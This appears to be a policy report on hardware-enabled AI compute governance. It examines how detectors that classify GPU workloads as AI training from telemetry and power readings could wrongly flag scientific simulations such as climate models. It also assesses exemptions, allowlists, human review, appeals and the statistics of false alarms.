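# Protecting scientific users from wrong flags under hardware-enabled AI governance: exemptions, allowlists, review and appeals

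## How a scientific computation could be flagged as AI training

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a security or reporting function, built into an AI chip or attached to it, that lets someone check or enforce a rule about the chip's use. Chips are easier to regulate than data and algorithms, which copy freely across borders. The specialised chips that train large AI models (accelerators, mostly graphics processors or GPUs) are scarce physical objects that draw a lot of power and come from a handful of companies. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the mechanisms into two classes. Some show governments or auditors how developers train their models, for instance by reporting reliably how much computation a training run used. Others enforce a limit, for instance by making a chip work only while it holds a valid licence.

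Scientists run climate models and molecular dynamics programs, which calculate how the atoms in a protein or a battery material move, on the same chips used to train AI. A mechanism meant to detect AI training may therefore flag a simulation by mistake. Depending on the response, that mistake could cause anything from an unnecessary email to a month of lost work. Proposals for limiting this harm fall into four kinds: exempting registered facilities, approving declared workloads in advance, requiring human review before anyone slows a computation, and allowing appeals.

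Rules aimed at high-end data-centre AI chips could affect scientific users, because supercomputing centres buy these chips too. O'Gara and colleagues want governance to concentrate on frontier developers, who may use more than 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for one system, and to leave startups and academic researchers alone. They add that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed at those chips should barely affect anything outside AI. This argument is good for people with laptops but weaker for supercomputing centres. A function that a designer builds into a chip model also goes to every buyer of that model, so sparing academic researchers takes a deliberate rule.

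### From telemetry to action

Imagine a climate-modelling centre with 2,000 H100s. A researcher there submits a simulation of the Indian monsoon over the coming century, which will occupy 512 of the chips for ten days.

While the job runs, the chips produce telemetry, meaning readings of power draw, processor use, memory traffic and traffic between chips. Operators already collect these readings to find faults and save electricity. NVIDIA offers its data-centre customers a free service for this, Fleet Intelligence, in which a small program on each machine streams the readings to a central dashboard. These readings show how hard a chip is working but don't contain the researcher's code or data.

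A detector is a program that uses hardware readings to classify computations as training or not training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes detectors that use power consumption and network bandwidth for a whole cluster, and processor use and memory bandwidth for each machine. Another candidate signal is the share of a chip's instructions that are multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. This is the basic step of matrix multiplication, which makes up most of training. Researchers report high accuracy for such detectors in cooperative settings, but overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often a simulation would be flagged.

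Suppose that on the second day the detector reports that the monsoon job looks like training. That report is the flag. It is a suspicion, and the simulation is still running at full speed.

The action is what a person or a piece of hardware does in response to the flag. An official might file the flag and do nothing more, or write to the centre for an explanation. A stricter system might throttle the 512 chips, meaning slow them deliberately without switching them off, or halt the job. Nearly all the harm to the researcher comes from the action, so it helps to consider it separately from the flag when judging a proposal. Ansari classifies 20 proposed mechanisms by whether they monitor, verify or enforce, and a detector belongs entirely to monitoring.

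Designs differ widely in how directly a measurement leads to a restriction. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software collects telemetry but cannot disable a chip or change its behaviour remotely, TechSpot reports. At the opposite extreme, Ansari also reviews proposals for a tamper-proof cap that would stop a chip automatically after a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps by which regulators measure a training run). A related design gives each chip a usage allowance that shrinks with every authorised computation. Neither needs a detector, because both can simply count operations, whatever the operations are for. Unless designers find a way to count only training, the monsoon simulation would use up its allowance much as a language model would, and could be stopped without ever being flagged.

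Ansari rates coarse power monitoring as deployable today, along with workload classification where the operator cooperates. Counting and capping operations on the chip still needs research. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop this, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If those estimates are roughly right, detectors could monitor scientific machines for years before any chip can throttle itself. Until then, people would act on flags through enquiries, audits and account suspensions.

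### Why a simulation looks like training

The crudest similarity is in electricity use. Training a large model draws high power steadily for days or weeks. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a large language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. The imaginary monsoon job would draw more, about 180 kilowatts, even if its 512 H100s ran at only half their rated 700 watts each. A meter on the building's supply would register a large, steady load in both cases, and Ansari concludes that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling.

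In finer readings, AI training and climate simulation can both appear as alternating bursts of calculation and communication. In the most common form of training, each chip processes its own share of the examples, then all the chips pool their corrections to the model, and the cycle repeats. In a climate simulation, each chip advances its own patch of atmosphere by a few minutes of simulated time, then swaps the values along the patch's edges with the chips that hold the neighbouring patches. Training usually combines results from every chip, while the simulation mostly exchanges them between neighbours. A detector with readings for each network link might be able to use this difference, but one that receives only the total traffic could not.

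Numerical precision used to distinguish AI training from scientific simulation more clearly. Training tolerates rounding error well, so developers store most numbers in 16 bits or fewer, whereas simulation codes traditionally use 64 bits because small errors can build up over millions of steps. But chip designers have put most of their recent speed gains into low-precision arithmetic, so scientists have rewritten parts of their codes to use 32 or even 16 bits. Some climate models now also replace a slow component, such as cloud physics, with a small pretrained neural network. Running that network inside the simulation is not training, but it involves a lot of the same matrix multiplication.

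A traditional 64-bit code that spends most of its time waiting for memory probably still looks quite unlike a language model in training. The simulations at risk of being flagged are those best adapted to modern accelerators, and these are likely to be the large, expensive runs whose interruption would harm a computing centre most.

### Three cases that look the same from outside

Complaints about "false positives" in science tend to run together three situations, and in each of them the climate centre receives an identical flag.

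The monsoon simulation is a clear case of a wrong flag because it involved no training. A better detector would make such flags less common. Only cases like this one count toward a detector's false-positive rate, the share of non-training cases that it flags.

Now suppose that a team at the centre trains a small neural network to imitate the rainfall calculations in its climate model, using 64 H100 chips for three days. An H100 performs about 989 trillion half-precision operations a second at its peak. If the team achieves 40% of that, a fair guess for a well-run job, the run uses about 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, about 1,500 times as much. The detector correctly identified the run as AI training, but the run is far below any limit that a government has set. Improving the detector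 would not help this team, which needs a rule that takes size into account and a way to establish the size.

The remaining case is a large scientific model that does cross the limit. At the same 40%, the centre would have to devote all 2,000 of its chips to a single training run for about 146 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, or for four years to reach 10²⁶, the figure above which US Executive Order 14110 once required developers to report. Such runs will therefore be uncommon at a centre of that size, though bigger machines exist. When one does happen, the flag is correct, and the open policy question is whether a rule written with chatbots and bioweapons in mind should apply to a model that forecasts rain. O'Gara and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems, and the EU figure also applies to general-purpose models, so a specialised weather model might fall outside both. Telemetry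 can't show whether a model is general-purpose, so somebody would have to look at the model or take the centre's word for it.

Counting flags on small neural networks together with flags on computations that involve no AI training is misleading. If a university receives ten flags in a year and nine concern small neural networks, calling all ten false positives makes the detector look less accurate than it is and hides the actual fault, a rule that triggers action regardless of the network's size. The detector's developer could also truthfully report very few wrong flags while scientists still had to spend time explaining small networks to a regulator.

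### Four protections

Each of the four protections interrupts the process at a different step between collecting telemetry and acting on it. For the climate centre, they would work roughly as follows.

- A registered-facility exemption frees a named computing centre from some monitoring or enforcement in return for conditions. The climate centre registers, agrees to yearly inspections of its job records, and the regulator stops running the detector on its chips.
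- A declared-workload allowlist is a list of programs or jobs that users have described and a regulator has approved in advance. The centre submits its monsoon code, with the number of chips and the running time it expects, and a flag on that job leads to no action if the job runs as declared.
- Human review before throttling puts a person between the flag and the slowdown. The flag on day two goes to an analyst, who telephones the centre and looks at its job records while the simulation carries on at full speed.
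- An appeal lets a user contest an action after the fact. The regulator has already throttled the 512 chips; the centre sends its evidence to somebody who did not make the original decision and asks for full speed back, and perhaps for replacement computing time.

Exemptions, allowlists, review and appeals do not all suit the same case. The exemption would cover even the large scientific model, which makes it attractive to the centre but worries a regulator, who has to consider what else might run there. An allowlist works better for a code that the centre runs every month than for one that a doctoral student changes every afternoon. Review can resolve any of the three cases if the analyst has authority to consider the job's size and purpose as well as whether it was training. An appeal cannot recover the days that a job has already lost.

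### What exists in December 2026

No law in force requires a chip to detect what kind of computation it is running. Where governments have set compute thresholds, they rely on developers to report their own figures. Ansari finds that the EU AI Act, the UK's voluntary arrangements and US Executive Order 14110 (revoked in January 2025) all rely on this self-reporting, with no independent technical means of checking the figures.

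US export controls have recently moved closer to regulating how chips are used, but they depend on who the customer is. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarises a rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of a measure called total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H100s. To apply it, a supplier has to find out who a data centre's customers are and how much capacity they get. The threshold is the same whether those customers train language models or simulate monsoons.

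The bill people most often mention in this connection is the Chip Security Act, which concerns where chips are. It aims to keep exported AI chips from being smuggled to foreign adversaries, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The committee advanced it on 26 March. By July, there was a move to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, held out until 3 December, when he signalled his support, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that his was the last approval negotiators needed to attach the Chip Security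 Act and two companion bills. As of 4 December, the Act was on its way into the defence bill but was not yet law. The text of the final package was still to come, so the Act's wording may differ from the versions already public.

The fullest recent version is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which the bill's sponsor, Huizenga (2026), offered to the House in June. It gives the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require that AI chips going abroad have a "chip security mechanism" that can verify whether someone has diverted them illegally. The term includes location checks that work by exchanging signals with a trusted server, but also periodic on-site audits, so an inspector with an inventory list could satisfy it. The text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing, or to apply the requirements to chips inside the United States. The climate centre would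 therefore face location or inventory checks on newly exported chips if it were in Hamburg, but would be unaffected if it were in Colorado.

Two provisions still matter to scientific users. The first would require Commerce to conduct later reviews of possible improvements, including any method it considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips. Those reviews could conceivably lead to workload detection, but that would take a further decision by Commerce, and the quoted phrase sits among provisions about smuggling and tampering. The second provision covers failed location checks. Commerce may require a report whenever a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has not reached someone barred from having it, but it must allow a reasonable time for someone to verify or repair the mechanism. This is a modest form of review before action, though for a different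 kind of wrong flag. The March text, which *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes at length, had the same allowance for repairs but made reporting compulsory.

NVIDIA has meanwhile gone further than the law. Its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, was optional when the company first described it. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that cloud firms outside the United States that rent out its chips will have to use the service to prove each chip's identity and location. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that those records are used in Commerce Department audits and that the service already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. A scientist who rents time from such a firm will be working on chips that run the software. The firms have to prove only identity and location, but the service also collects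 power draw, processor use, memory bandwidth and the state of the links between chips, which are much the same readings a workload detector would need.

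## What laboratory tests show about wrong flags

Three research groups have tested training detectors, each using a different kind of measurement. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used telemetry that NVIDIA chips already produce. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the readings of a power meter on the supply to a whole data centre. All three groups mainly studied operators who try to disguise training, and they found that most disguises fail or make the training much less efficient. They treated wrong flags on innocent work as a side issue, so the figures that matter to scientific users are scattered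 through the papers and sometimes missing.

### What the researchers measured

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
| Measurement | Nine counters on the chip, read once a second | Current drawn by one GPU, read 10 million times a second | Simulated power of a facility, read 20 times a second |
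| Hardware | Nine GPU models, at most eight GPUs at once | One H200 | None for the detection tests |
| Material | 1,404 runs | 930 undisguised recordings of five seconds each | 200 five-minute traces of each kind of load |
| Scientific computing | 65 runs | Single operations, such as a Fourier transform | One artificial repeating load |

Only Rahman and Tajdari treat scientific programs as a separate group. Of their 1,404 runs, 867 were training and 352 were inference, which is using a trained model to answer questions or label images. The other 185 involved no AI: 65 runs of scientific computing, 36 of cryptocurrency mining, 36 of rendering or video processing, 34 of an idle chip and 14 of miscellaneous work. Scientific computing made up less than 5% of the runs. They give two examples of it, a fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies, and an n-body simulation,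 which follows particles or stars as they pull on one another. They count 16 distinct non-AI programs in one place and 19 in another. On either count, the 65 scientific runs must be repeats of about a dozen programs at most.

The runs were also short, averaging just under three minutes each and taking about 65 hours of clock time in total. The monsoon simulation at the imaginary climate centre would last ten days, about 5,000 times as long as one run. A long simulation goes through phases that a three-minute run may not reach, such as writing the state of the atmosphere to disk.

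### How the same study can report 3% and zero

Rahman and Tajdari report an accuracy of 98.2% over 30-second windows, but the false-positive rate, 3.06% per window, matters more to an innocent user. They also report that the detector was 100% accurate on new undisguised runs, so it raised no wrong flags on them, as long as its examples included runs from the same GPU model.

Nobody disguises innocent work, so every non-training run in the collection is undisguised. The same detector, scored the same way, could not have produced both figures. The most likely difference is in the examples. The 3.06% comes from a test on 1,396 runs, almost the entire collection, so the test must include at least 413 of the 421 runs of disguised training. A detector that has to recognise training disguised as ordinary computing will tend to flag some ordinary computing too.

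The two figures may also count different things. The 3.06% is a share of windows, while the paper describes the 100% in terms of runs, and a run with one wrongly flagged window might still count as correct overall. The paper doesn't explain how runs were scored, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from this difference.

Neither figure quite fits a scientist whose program is new to the detector. In the test that gave 3.06%, the researchers kept all the windows from one run together, so no run supplied both examples and test cases. But the detector's examples could still include another run of the same program. When the researchers removed one program at a time from the undisguised examples and tested the detector on it, average accuracy was 97.6%. This test is closer to the climate centre's situation, but its accuracy figure reflects both missed training and wrong flags, so it isn't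 a false-positive rate.

The rate of wrong flags also depends on who sets the threshold. For each window, the detector gives a probability that the chip is training a model, and someone has to decide how high a probability counts as a flag. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for hidden training to set the threshold low and accept more wrong flags, and a cloud company to set it high to avoid annoying its customers. The 3.06% rate is for one threshold, and a regulator using the same software might well choose one that is worse for scientists. The number of jobs interrupted would also depend on how long they run and what happens after a flag.

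### Where the mistakes fell

Rahman and Tajdari's main text and appendices give no error rate for the 65 scientific runs, but their other figures allow a rough bound. The detector flagged 98.90% of all training windows, and 97.39% of the windows it flagged really were training. With a total of 26,496 windows, those percentages imply about 12,300 non-training windows, of which the detector wrongly flagged about 380. If scientific runs supplied windows in proportion to their number, they account for about 1,500 of the 12,300. The false-positive rate for scientific computing could then be anywhere from zero, if none of the 380 wrong flags fell on scientific windows, to about 25% per window, if all of them did.

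The true rate is probably nearer the low end, because inference uses the same neural networks as training and is more easily confused with it. An appendix to the paper gives some evidence for this. The researchers measured the arithmetic intensity (the number of calculations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory) of 286 non-training configurations. For 101 of them, or 35%, it fell within the range typical of training. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that this measure alone cannot identify training and that a detector has to follow the readings over time.

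But all 286 configurations were neural networks, mostly image classifiers and language models, and none was a simulation. A climate code rewritten to keep a modern GPU busy could fall into the same range as those 101 networks, and the paper doesn't report how the full detector would classify it.

Gargiulo and Kulp sorted their recordings into three classes: training, inference and non-AI work. They report 97% accuracy on language models that were not among the detector's examples. Training accounts for 510 of the 930 recordings, so a detector that labelled every recording as training would be 54.8% accurate while flagging every innocent one. The real detector is far better than that, but accuracy alone doesn't show how often it flags innocent work.

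At 97% accuracy, the detector made about 32 mistakes in 930 recordings. The published results don't show which classes it confused, so the false-positive rate among the 250 non-AI recordings could be anywhere from zero to about 13% per recording. The upper figure assumes that all 32 mistakes were non-AI recordings classified as training. Some of the mistakes, such as labelling a Fourier transform as inference, may also be harmless under a rule about training.

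They do report one direct measurement of added wrong flags. To catch training that the detector had labelled as inference, they added a second check and set its threshold so that it raised no new false alarms on their undisguised recordings. When they instead chose the threshold using some of those recordings and tested it on the rest, the check added between 0.6 and 2.5 percentage points to the false-alarm rate, depending on the version of the detector. A developer who truthfully reports zero wrong flags on the data used to tune a detector may therefore still badly underestimate how often it will wrongly flag new customers.

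### Kernels are not applications

Gargiulo and Kulp's collection has 25 non-AI items, each recorded ten times. One is an idle chip. Most of the others are kernels, the individual routines that a program sends to a GPU, such as a single sort or matrix multiplication. In each five-second recording, the chip repeated the same item without a break.

Some of these kernels are common in science: two kinds of Fourier transform, a random-number generator, and the multiplication of a sparse matrix (one that is mostly zeros) by a vector, which many engineering and climate programs use to solve their equations. Others, such as softmax and layer normalisation, are components of neural networks. The matrix multiplications whose names include a number format all use 16 or 8 bits, and no kernel is labelled as 64-bit arithmetic, the traditional format for simulation.

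A scientific application combines many kernels. In each step, a molecular dynamics program might calculate the forces between nearby atoms, use Fourier transforms for the long-range electrical forces, move every atom slightly, then exchange data with neighbouring chips. It occasionally also rebuilds its list of nearby atoms or writes the atoms' positions to disk. The chip's power draw rises and falls as the work changes, in a pattern that depends on the order of the kernels and how long each one takes.

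Testing kernels one at a time doesn't show how a detector would classify a program that combines them. A detector might correctly classify a Fourier transform as non-AI work when it runs alone, yet flag a program that alternates between Fourier transforms, dense arithmetic and pauses for communication. Such tests could also overstate the risk of wrong flags, since a real application might have irregular steps that make it easier to distinguish from training than any steady kernel. Rahman and Tajdari's n-body simulation is closer to a whole program, but it ran on a single machine.

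The best result for kernels comes from a follow-up by the facility study's first author, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026). Kimpson recorded an H200 over several days and ran detectors continuously over one day's data, raising an alarm only when at least three of five consecutive windows looked suspicious. The non-AI work included large matrix multiplications, memory-heavy kernels and artificial loads that repeat in a regular cycle. A detector whose examples included both AI training and non-AI kernels raised no alarm in 57 minutes of this work.

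That is encouraging, but 57 minutes is a short test. Kimpson calculates that the result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.2 alarms an hour, at the 95% confidence level. The detector was also trained on other recordings from the same chip, which is about the easiest case for it.

### A rhythm that simulations may share with training

A meter on the building's supply gives a detector much less information, because it records only the combined power of everything on that supply. Kimpson and colleagues therefore look for the repeating power cycle that training produces. Power is high while the chips calculate and lower while they exchange results, and in training this cycle repeats roughly once a second. The detector searches each five-minute trace for a persistent cycle of 0.3 to 1.7 repetitions a second, and can follow the cycle if its speed drifts.

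With its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of simulated traces from a facility running its declared workload, the detector found at least 96% of large undisguised training runs. The main declared workload was inference, with a few small training jobs in the background.

The 1% rate of wrong flags holds for a facility that behaves like the simulated one. The researchers built the inference part of the simulation from published descriptions of how companies serve language models, and have not checked it against power measurements. In their model, answering users' requests makes power use fluctuate with no steady rhythm. This is reasonable for a busy chatbot, but it makes inference differ from training in exactly the feature the detector uses. A supercomputing centre whose ordinary work has a rhythm could see a much higher rate.

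In an appendix the authors tried five artificial loads that were not training a model:

- a training loop that performs every step and then throws away each update;
- a loop that calculates gradients, the corrections that training would apply to a model, but never applies them;
- a non-AI program with a training-like cycle;
- a hardware power controller that switches the load up and down every two and a half seconds;
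- inference with requests arriving in regular waves.

Researchers scored 200 traces of each workload with three detection rules, each set to wrongly flag 1% of simulated inference traces. Every rule classified at least 97% of each workload's traces as training. The method therefore detects work that runs on a periodic schedule, regardless of its purpose.

A detector that has only the power trace must give the same answer for any two computations that produce the same trace, however well designed it is. Measuring the height of the peaks does not solve this, because power is the number of operations per second multiplied by the energy per operation, and the meter records only the product. A faster meter can reveal finer detail, but it would not separate real training from a loop that discards its updates, because the chip performs the same steps in both.

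The test load most relevant to scientists is the non-AI program. This load was the simulated training signal with its jumps between high and low power smoothed over half a second, so it resembled training by design. The test shows that the detector would flag a scientific simulation with this power pattern, but it doesn't measure how many real simulations have one.

Rough arithmetic suggests that the imaginary monsoon simulation could repeat work at a rate within the range that the detector searches. It covers a century in ten days, so one simulated hour takes about one second. If the model advances the atmosphere in five-minute steps, it takes about twelve steps a second, which is too fast for that range. But climate models often recalculate radiation, the passage of sunlight and heat through the air, only about once per simulated hour, because the calculation takes a lot of computing. That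 would add a burst of work once a second, near the middle of the range. Only measurement would show whether the burst changes the centre's power draw enough to trigger a flag.

Some weather centres also use a method similar to the gradient loop, running a forecast model forwards and then a companion program backwards to find the starting conditions that best fit the observations. None of these studies recorded such a program, so its power draw may not resemble the loop's. Similarly, a climate model that calls a pretrained neural network at fixed intervals might resemble the inference with regular waves.

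Hardware could add a regular rhythm to a simulation that has none. On an A100, an older NVIDIA chip, Kimpson and colleagues measured an oscillation at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second caused by the card's power management. It appeared when the load varied, but not when the chip was idle or under constant load. This should matter less in a large cluster, because the cards do not oscillate in step. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that the combined oscillation grows only with the square root of the number of cards. With 512 cards it would be about 23 times as large as with one, while a synchronised training cycle would be 512 times as large. They also suggest that a verifier could keep a list of each facility's known harmless signals.

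### Innocent work that the detector had not met

The clearest evidence against relying on laboratory error rates comes from tests on innocent AI work. Gargiulo and Kulp published two versions of their detector, one built from ordinary recordings and a hardened one built from those plus examples of disguised training. Kimpson applied both to new recordings from the same type of chip while a small language model read prompts. Reading prompts is part of inference, not training, so every flag was wrong. The ordinary version flagged 2.4% of the five-second windows, or about 4 out of 170, and the hardened version flagged all of them.

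The hardened version was better at catching hidden training. It detected all three of Kimpson's runs in which training shared the chip with inference, while the ordinary version missed one completely. A regulator who chose between them by how well they catch cheating would have picked the one that flagged an innocent activity every time. The regulator could not have predicted those false flags from the published detectors.

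Kimpson also built a detector from 300 new recordings made to Gargiulo and Kulp's design. It flagged 100% of the windows in which the model read prompts and none of those in which it wrote answers. The average, a false-positive rate of 50% per window, describes neither activity. A user would get constant flags or none, depending entirely on which program they run.

Differences in equipment may explain some of this. Kimpson recorded at a lower rate than Gargiulo and Kulp, and the two studies filtered the signal and summarised it differently. His language model had 168 million parameters, while theirs had at least 4 billion. But a regulator who moved a detector from a laboratory to a computing centre would face differences at least as large.

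Wrong flags fell sharply when Kimpson added prompt reading, the missing activity, to the detector's non-training examples. The new detector flagged only 4% of prompt-reading windows. The test favoured the detector, because it had learned from the same recordings he scored, but the size of the drop suggests that the choice of examples matters a great deal. A computing centre worried about wrong flags therefore has good reason to give the detector's builder recordings of the centre's main programs.

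### The test that nobody has run

None of these studies ran a complete scientific application across many nodes (the separate computers that make up a cluster) at a working computing centre. Rahman and Tajdari used one node at a time, with up to eight GPUs, and list larger clusters as future work. They also acknowledge that real data centres run a wider range of programs than they tested. Kimpson and colleagues plan to replace their simulated training with measurements from several GPUs, but did not yet have the equipment. Those measurements would make their figures for detecting training more convincing, but would help scientific users only if someone also measured scientific simulations.

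When a simulation runs across several nodes, its chips spend part of each step waiting for data from other machines, and those waits can create the regular dips in power that a detector uses to identify training. A detector that recorded which chips exchange data might still distinguish a climate simulation from training by the traffic between neighbouring chips. Rahman and Tajdari's counters, however, measure only how much data passes between a GPU and its host computer, not where it goes.

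A better test would run a centre's own programs at their normal size, remove each one in turn from the detector's examples, and report a separate false-positive rate for each. It would also have to count small neural networks separately. Rahman and Tajdari's training runs include one in which ResNet, an image classifier, learns from a standard set of 60,000 small pictures. Their scoring counts a flag on that run as a success, and it would do the same for a flag on the climate centre's small rainfall network.

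Much of the groundwork for such a test exists. *Minos* (2026) classifies the power use and performance of GPU programs on computing clusters, including programs for fluid dynamics, materials calculations and molecular dynamics. It is meant to help administrators save power, and it identifies a similar difficulty with unfamiliar work, since administrators cannot easily choose the right power-saving settings for a job unlike those already measured. Kimpson cites three earlier studies that identified programs on high-performance computers from their power draw, and points out that they assumed an operator with nothing to hide. That assumption is the right one for measuring wrong flags on honest scientists.

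## From an error rate to interrupted research

How much research a detector would interrupt depends on its false-positive rate, how rare reportable training is, how many times the detector tests each job, and what officials do with a flag. Even if somebody tested the detector on a computing centre's own programs and published an honest false-positive rate, we could not estimate the interruptions from that rate alone.

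### Why most flags could be wrong

A hypothetical group of computing centres runs 100,000 jobs a year. Of these, 100 jobs, or 1 in 1,000, are AI training so large that the law requires a report. We assume for now that the other 99,900 involve no AI training at all. We also assume that the detector has the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari found, so it catches 98.9% of training jobs and flags 3.06% of all other jobs.

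- Right flags: 98.9% of 100, or about 99.
- Wrong flags: 3.06% of 99,900, or about 3,057.

Only 99 of the 3,156 flags, or 3%, are right. In general, if b is the share of jobs that are reportable training, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

These inputs are illustrative. The 1 in 1,000 is a guess, and Rahman and Tajdari measured the 3.06% error rate per 30-second window. Applying that rate to whole jobs assumes that some rule combines all of a job's windows into one verdict with the same error rate.

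In the laboratory, 97% of this detector's flags were right, because training supplied about 54% of the windows. A much smaller share is right in the example because honest jobs outnumber reportable runs by 999 to 1. As a rule of thumb, about half the flags are right when the false-positive rate equals the share of jobs that are reportable. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the example would have about 100 wrong flags and 99 right ones. For nine flags in ten to be right, the rate would have to fall to about 0.011%, or one wrong flag in about 9,000 honest jobs.

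Computer security researchers met this problem decades ago. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office whose computers write a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from break-ins. If a detector caught every break-in and raised a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about a third of its alarms would still be false. Axelsson expected a security officer who saw mostly false alarms to learn to ignore them all. In the example above, an official who dismissed every flag unread would be right 97% of the time, so the temptation to do so would be strong.

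The example also leaves out small neural networks, like the one that imitates rainfall at the climate centre. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 jobs train such networks. The detector correctly flags 1,978 of them as training, but none is reportable. Only 2% of all flags then concern a reportable run. Cutting the false-positive rate from 3.06% to 0.1% raises that share to 4.5%, because the small networks still trigger 1,978 flags. The calculations below leave these networks out again to keep the numbers simple.

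### Testing one job hundreds of times

A detector that monitors a running job tests it repeatedly. Kimpson and colleagues set theirs to wrongly flag 1% of five-minute windows from legitimate jobs, and a day contains 288 such windows. If the windows are independent, a legitimate job that runs all day has a 94% chance of at least one wrong flag (1 − 0.99²⁸⁸). The monsoon simulation, which runs for ten days, would get about 29 on average.

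Scientists make the same mistake when they keep checking an experiment and stop as soon as the result looks significant. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces warnings about this habit back to the 1940s.

A much stricter threshold for each window would reduce wrong flags, but the detector would miss more disguised training. To keep the chance of a wrong flag near 0.1% over a whole day, it could flag only 1 innocent window in 288,000. Finding that threshold would require at least 288,000 innocent windows, or 1,000 days of recordings.

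Kimpson and colleagues instead let evidence build up over the day, with what statisticians call an anytime-valid test. It works as follows.

1. The detector scores a five-minute window for how strong and persistent its power cycle is.
2. It compares the score with those of 5,000 simulated windows from a facility with no large training run. If 49 of them score at least as high, the window gets a p-value of about 1%, meaning that an innocent window would look this suspicious about one time in a hundred.
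3. It turns the p-value into a multiplier, 1 ÷ (2√p). A p-value of 1% gives 5, while an unremarkable 50% gives 0.71.
4. It keeps a running total, which starts at 1, and multiplies it by each window's multiplier in turn.
5. It raises an alarm the first time the total passes 1,000.

Ramdas and colleagues explain such tests through betting. The running total is the money held by a gambler who starts with one coin and bets in each window that the facility is training. On innocent windows the multiplier averages no more than 1, so the gambler makes no profit on average. The chance of ever holding 1,000 coins is then at most 1 in 1,000, because a higher chance would make the gambler's average holdings exceed the one-coin stake. This limit holds however long the game lasts, so an inspector can check the total at any time without invalidating the test.

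Undisguised training can pass 1,000 within ten minutes, because a window that scores higher than all 5,000 innocent ones has a multiplier of 35, and two in a row bring the total to 1,250. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test raised three alarms, a rate of 0.15%. With so few alarms, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.05% and 0.44%. The test caught 87% of training runs within a day when the operator used the most effective disguise the researchers found.

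The 0.1% limit applies separately each time the total starts from 1. That suits a job with a clear beginning, but a building's power meter runs all year. If the meter's operator restarted the total every morning, a centre that never trained anything would have up to a 31% chance of at least one alarm in a year.

### Errors that arrive together

The betting argument works only if the gambler can't predict an innocent window from earlier windows. Kimpson and colleagues assume that innocent windows are independent, but warn that false alarms might be more correlated at a real facility than at their simulated one, for example because a background load persists for weeks.

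A scientific simulation could easily break the assumption, because it repeats the same steps for days. Suppose the monsoon job's hourly radiation calculation gives it a rhythm that only 1 innocent window in 100 would match. The next few windows will probably have the same rhythm. Each matching window multiplies the total by 5, so after five windows, or 25 minutes, the total reaches 3,125.

In the worst case, each job's score never changes. Any job with a p-value below about 24% would have a multiplier large enough to carry it past 1,000 within 288 windows, so the test would wrongly flag about 24% of honest jobs in a day instead of 0.1%. Real programs presumably fall between this case and independent scores, though Kimpson's detector that flagged all prompt reading and no answer writing came close to the worst case.

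Correlation has the opposite effect on the simple rule of flagging any suspicious window. If each honest job looked suspicious in every window or in none, 1% of honest jobs would get flags all day and the rest would get none. The 94% figure would then greatly overstate the share of jobs affected. Anyone comparing two monitoring schemes needs to know how errors cluster as well as how common they are.

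Some of the best evidence on correlated errors comes from forecasting. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar betting test, which monitors a forecasting model's errors and raises an alarm when they seem to change. In simulations where nothing had changed, the test raised false alarms in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when each score used fresh data, in line with its 5% limit. When the scores overlapped, so that each shared 95 of its 96 values with the one before, it raised false alarms in 58 or 59 of 60 runs.

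Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, found alarms in all 135 runs on real records of electricity use, traffic and weather, where the textbook guarantee would allow about 7. Some of those alarms may have been justified, because real records change over time. But their monitor also raised alarms in all 60 runs on artificial data with no underlying change. When they fed it independent scores directly, it raised alarms in at most 1 of 60 runs.

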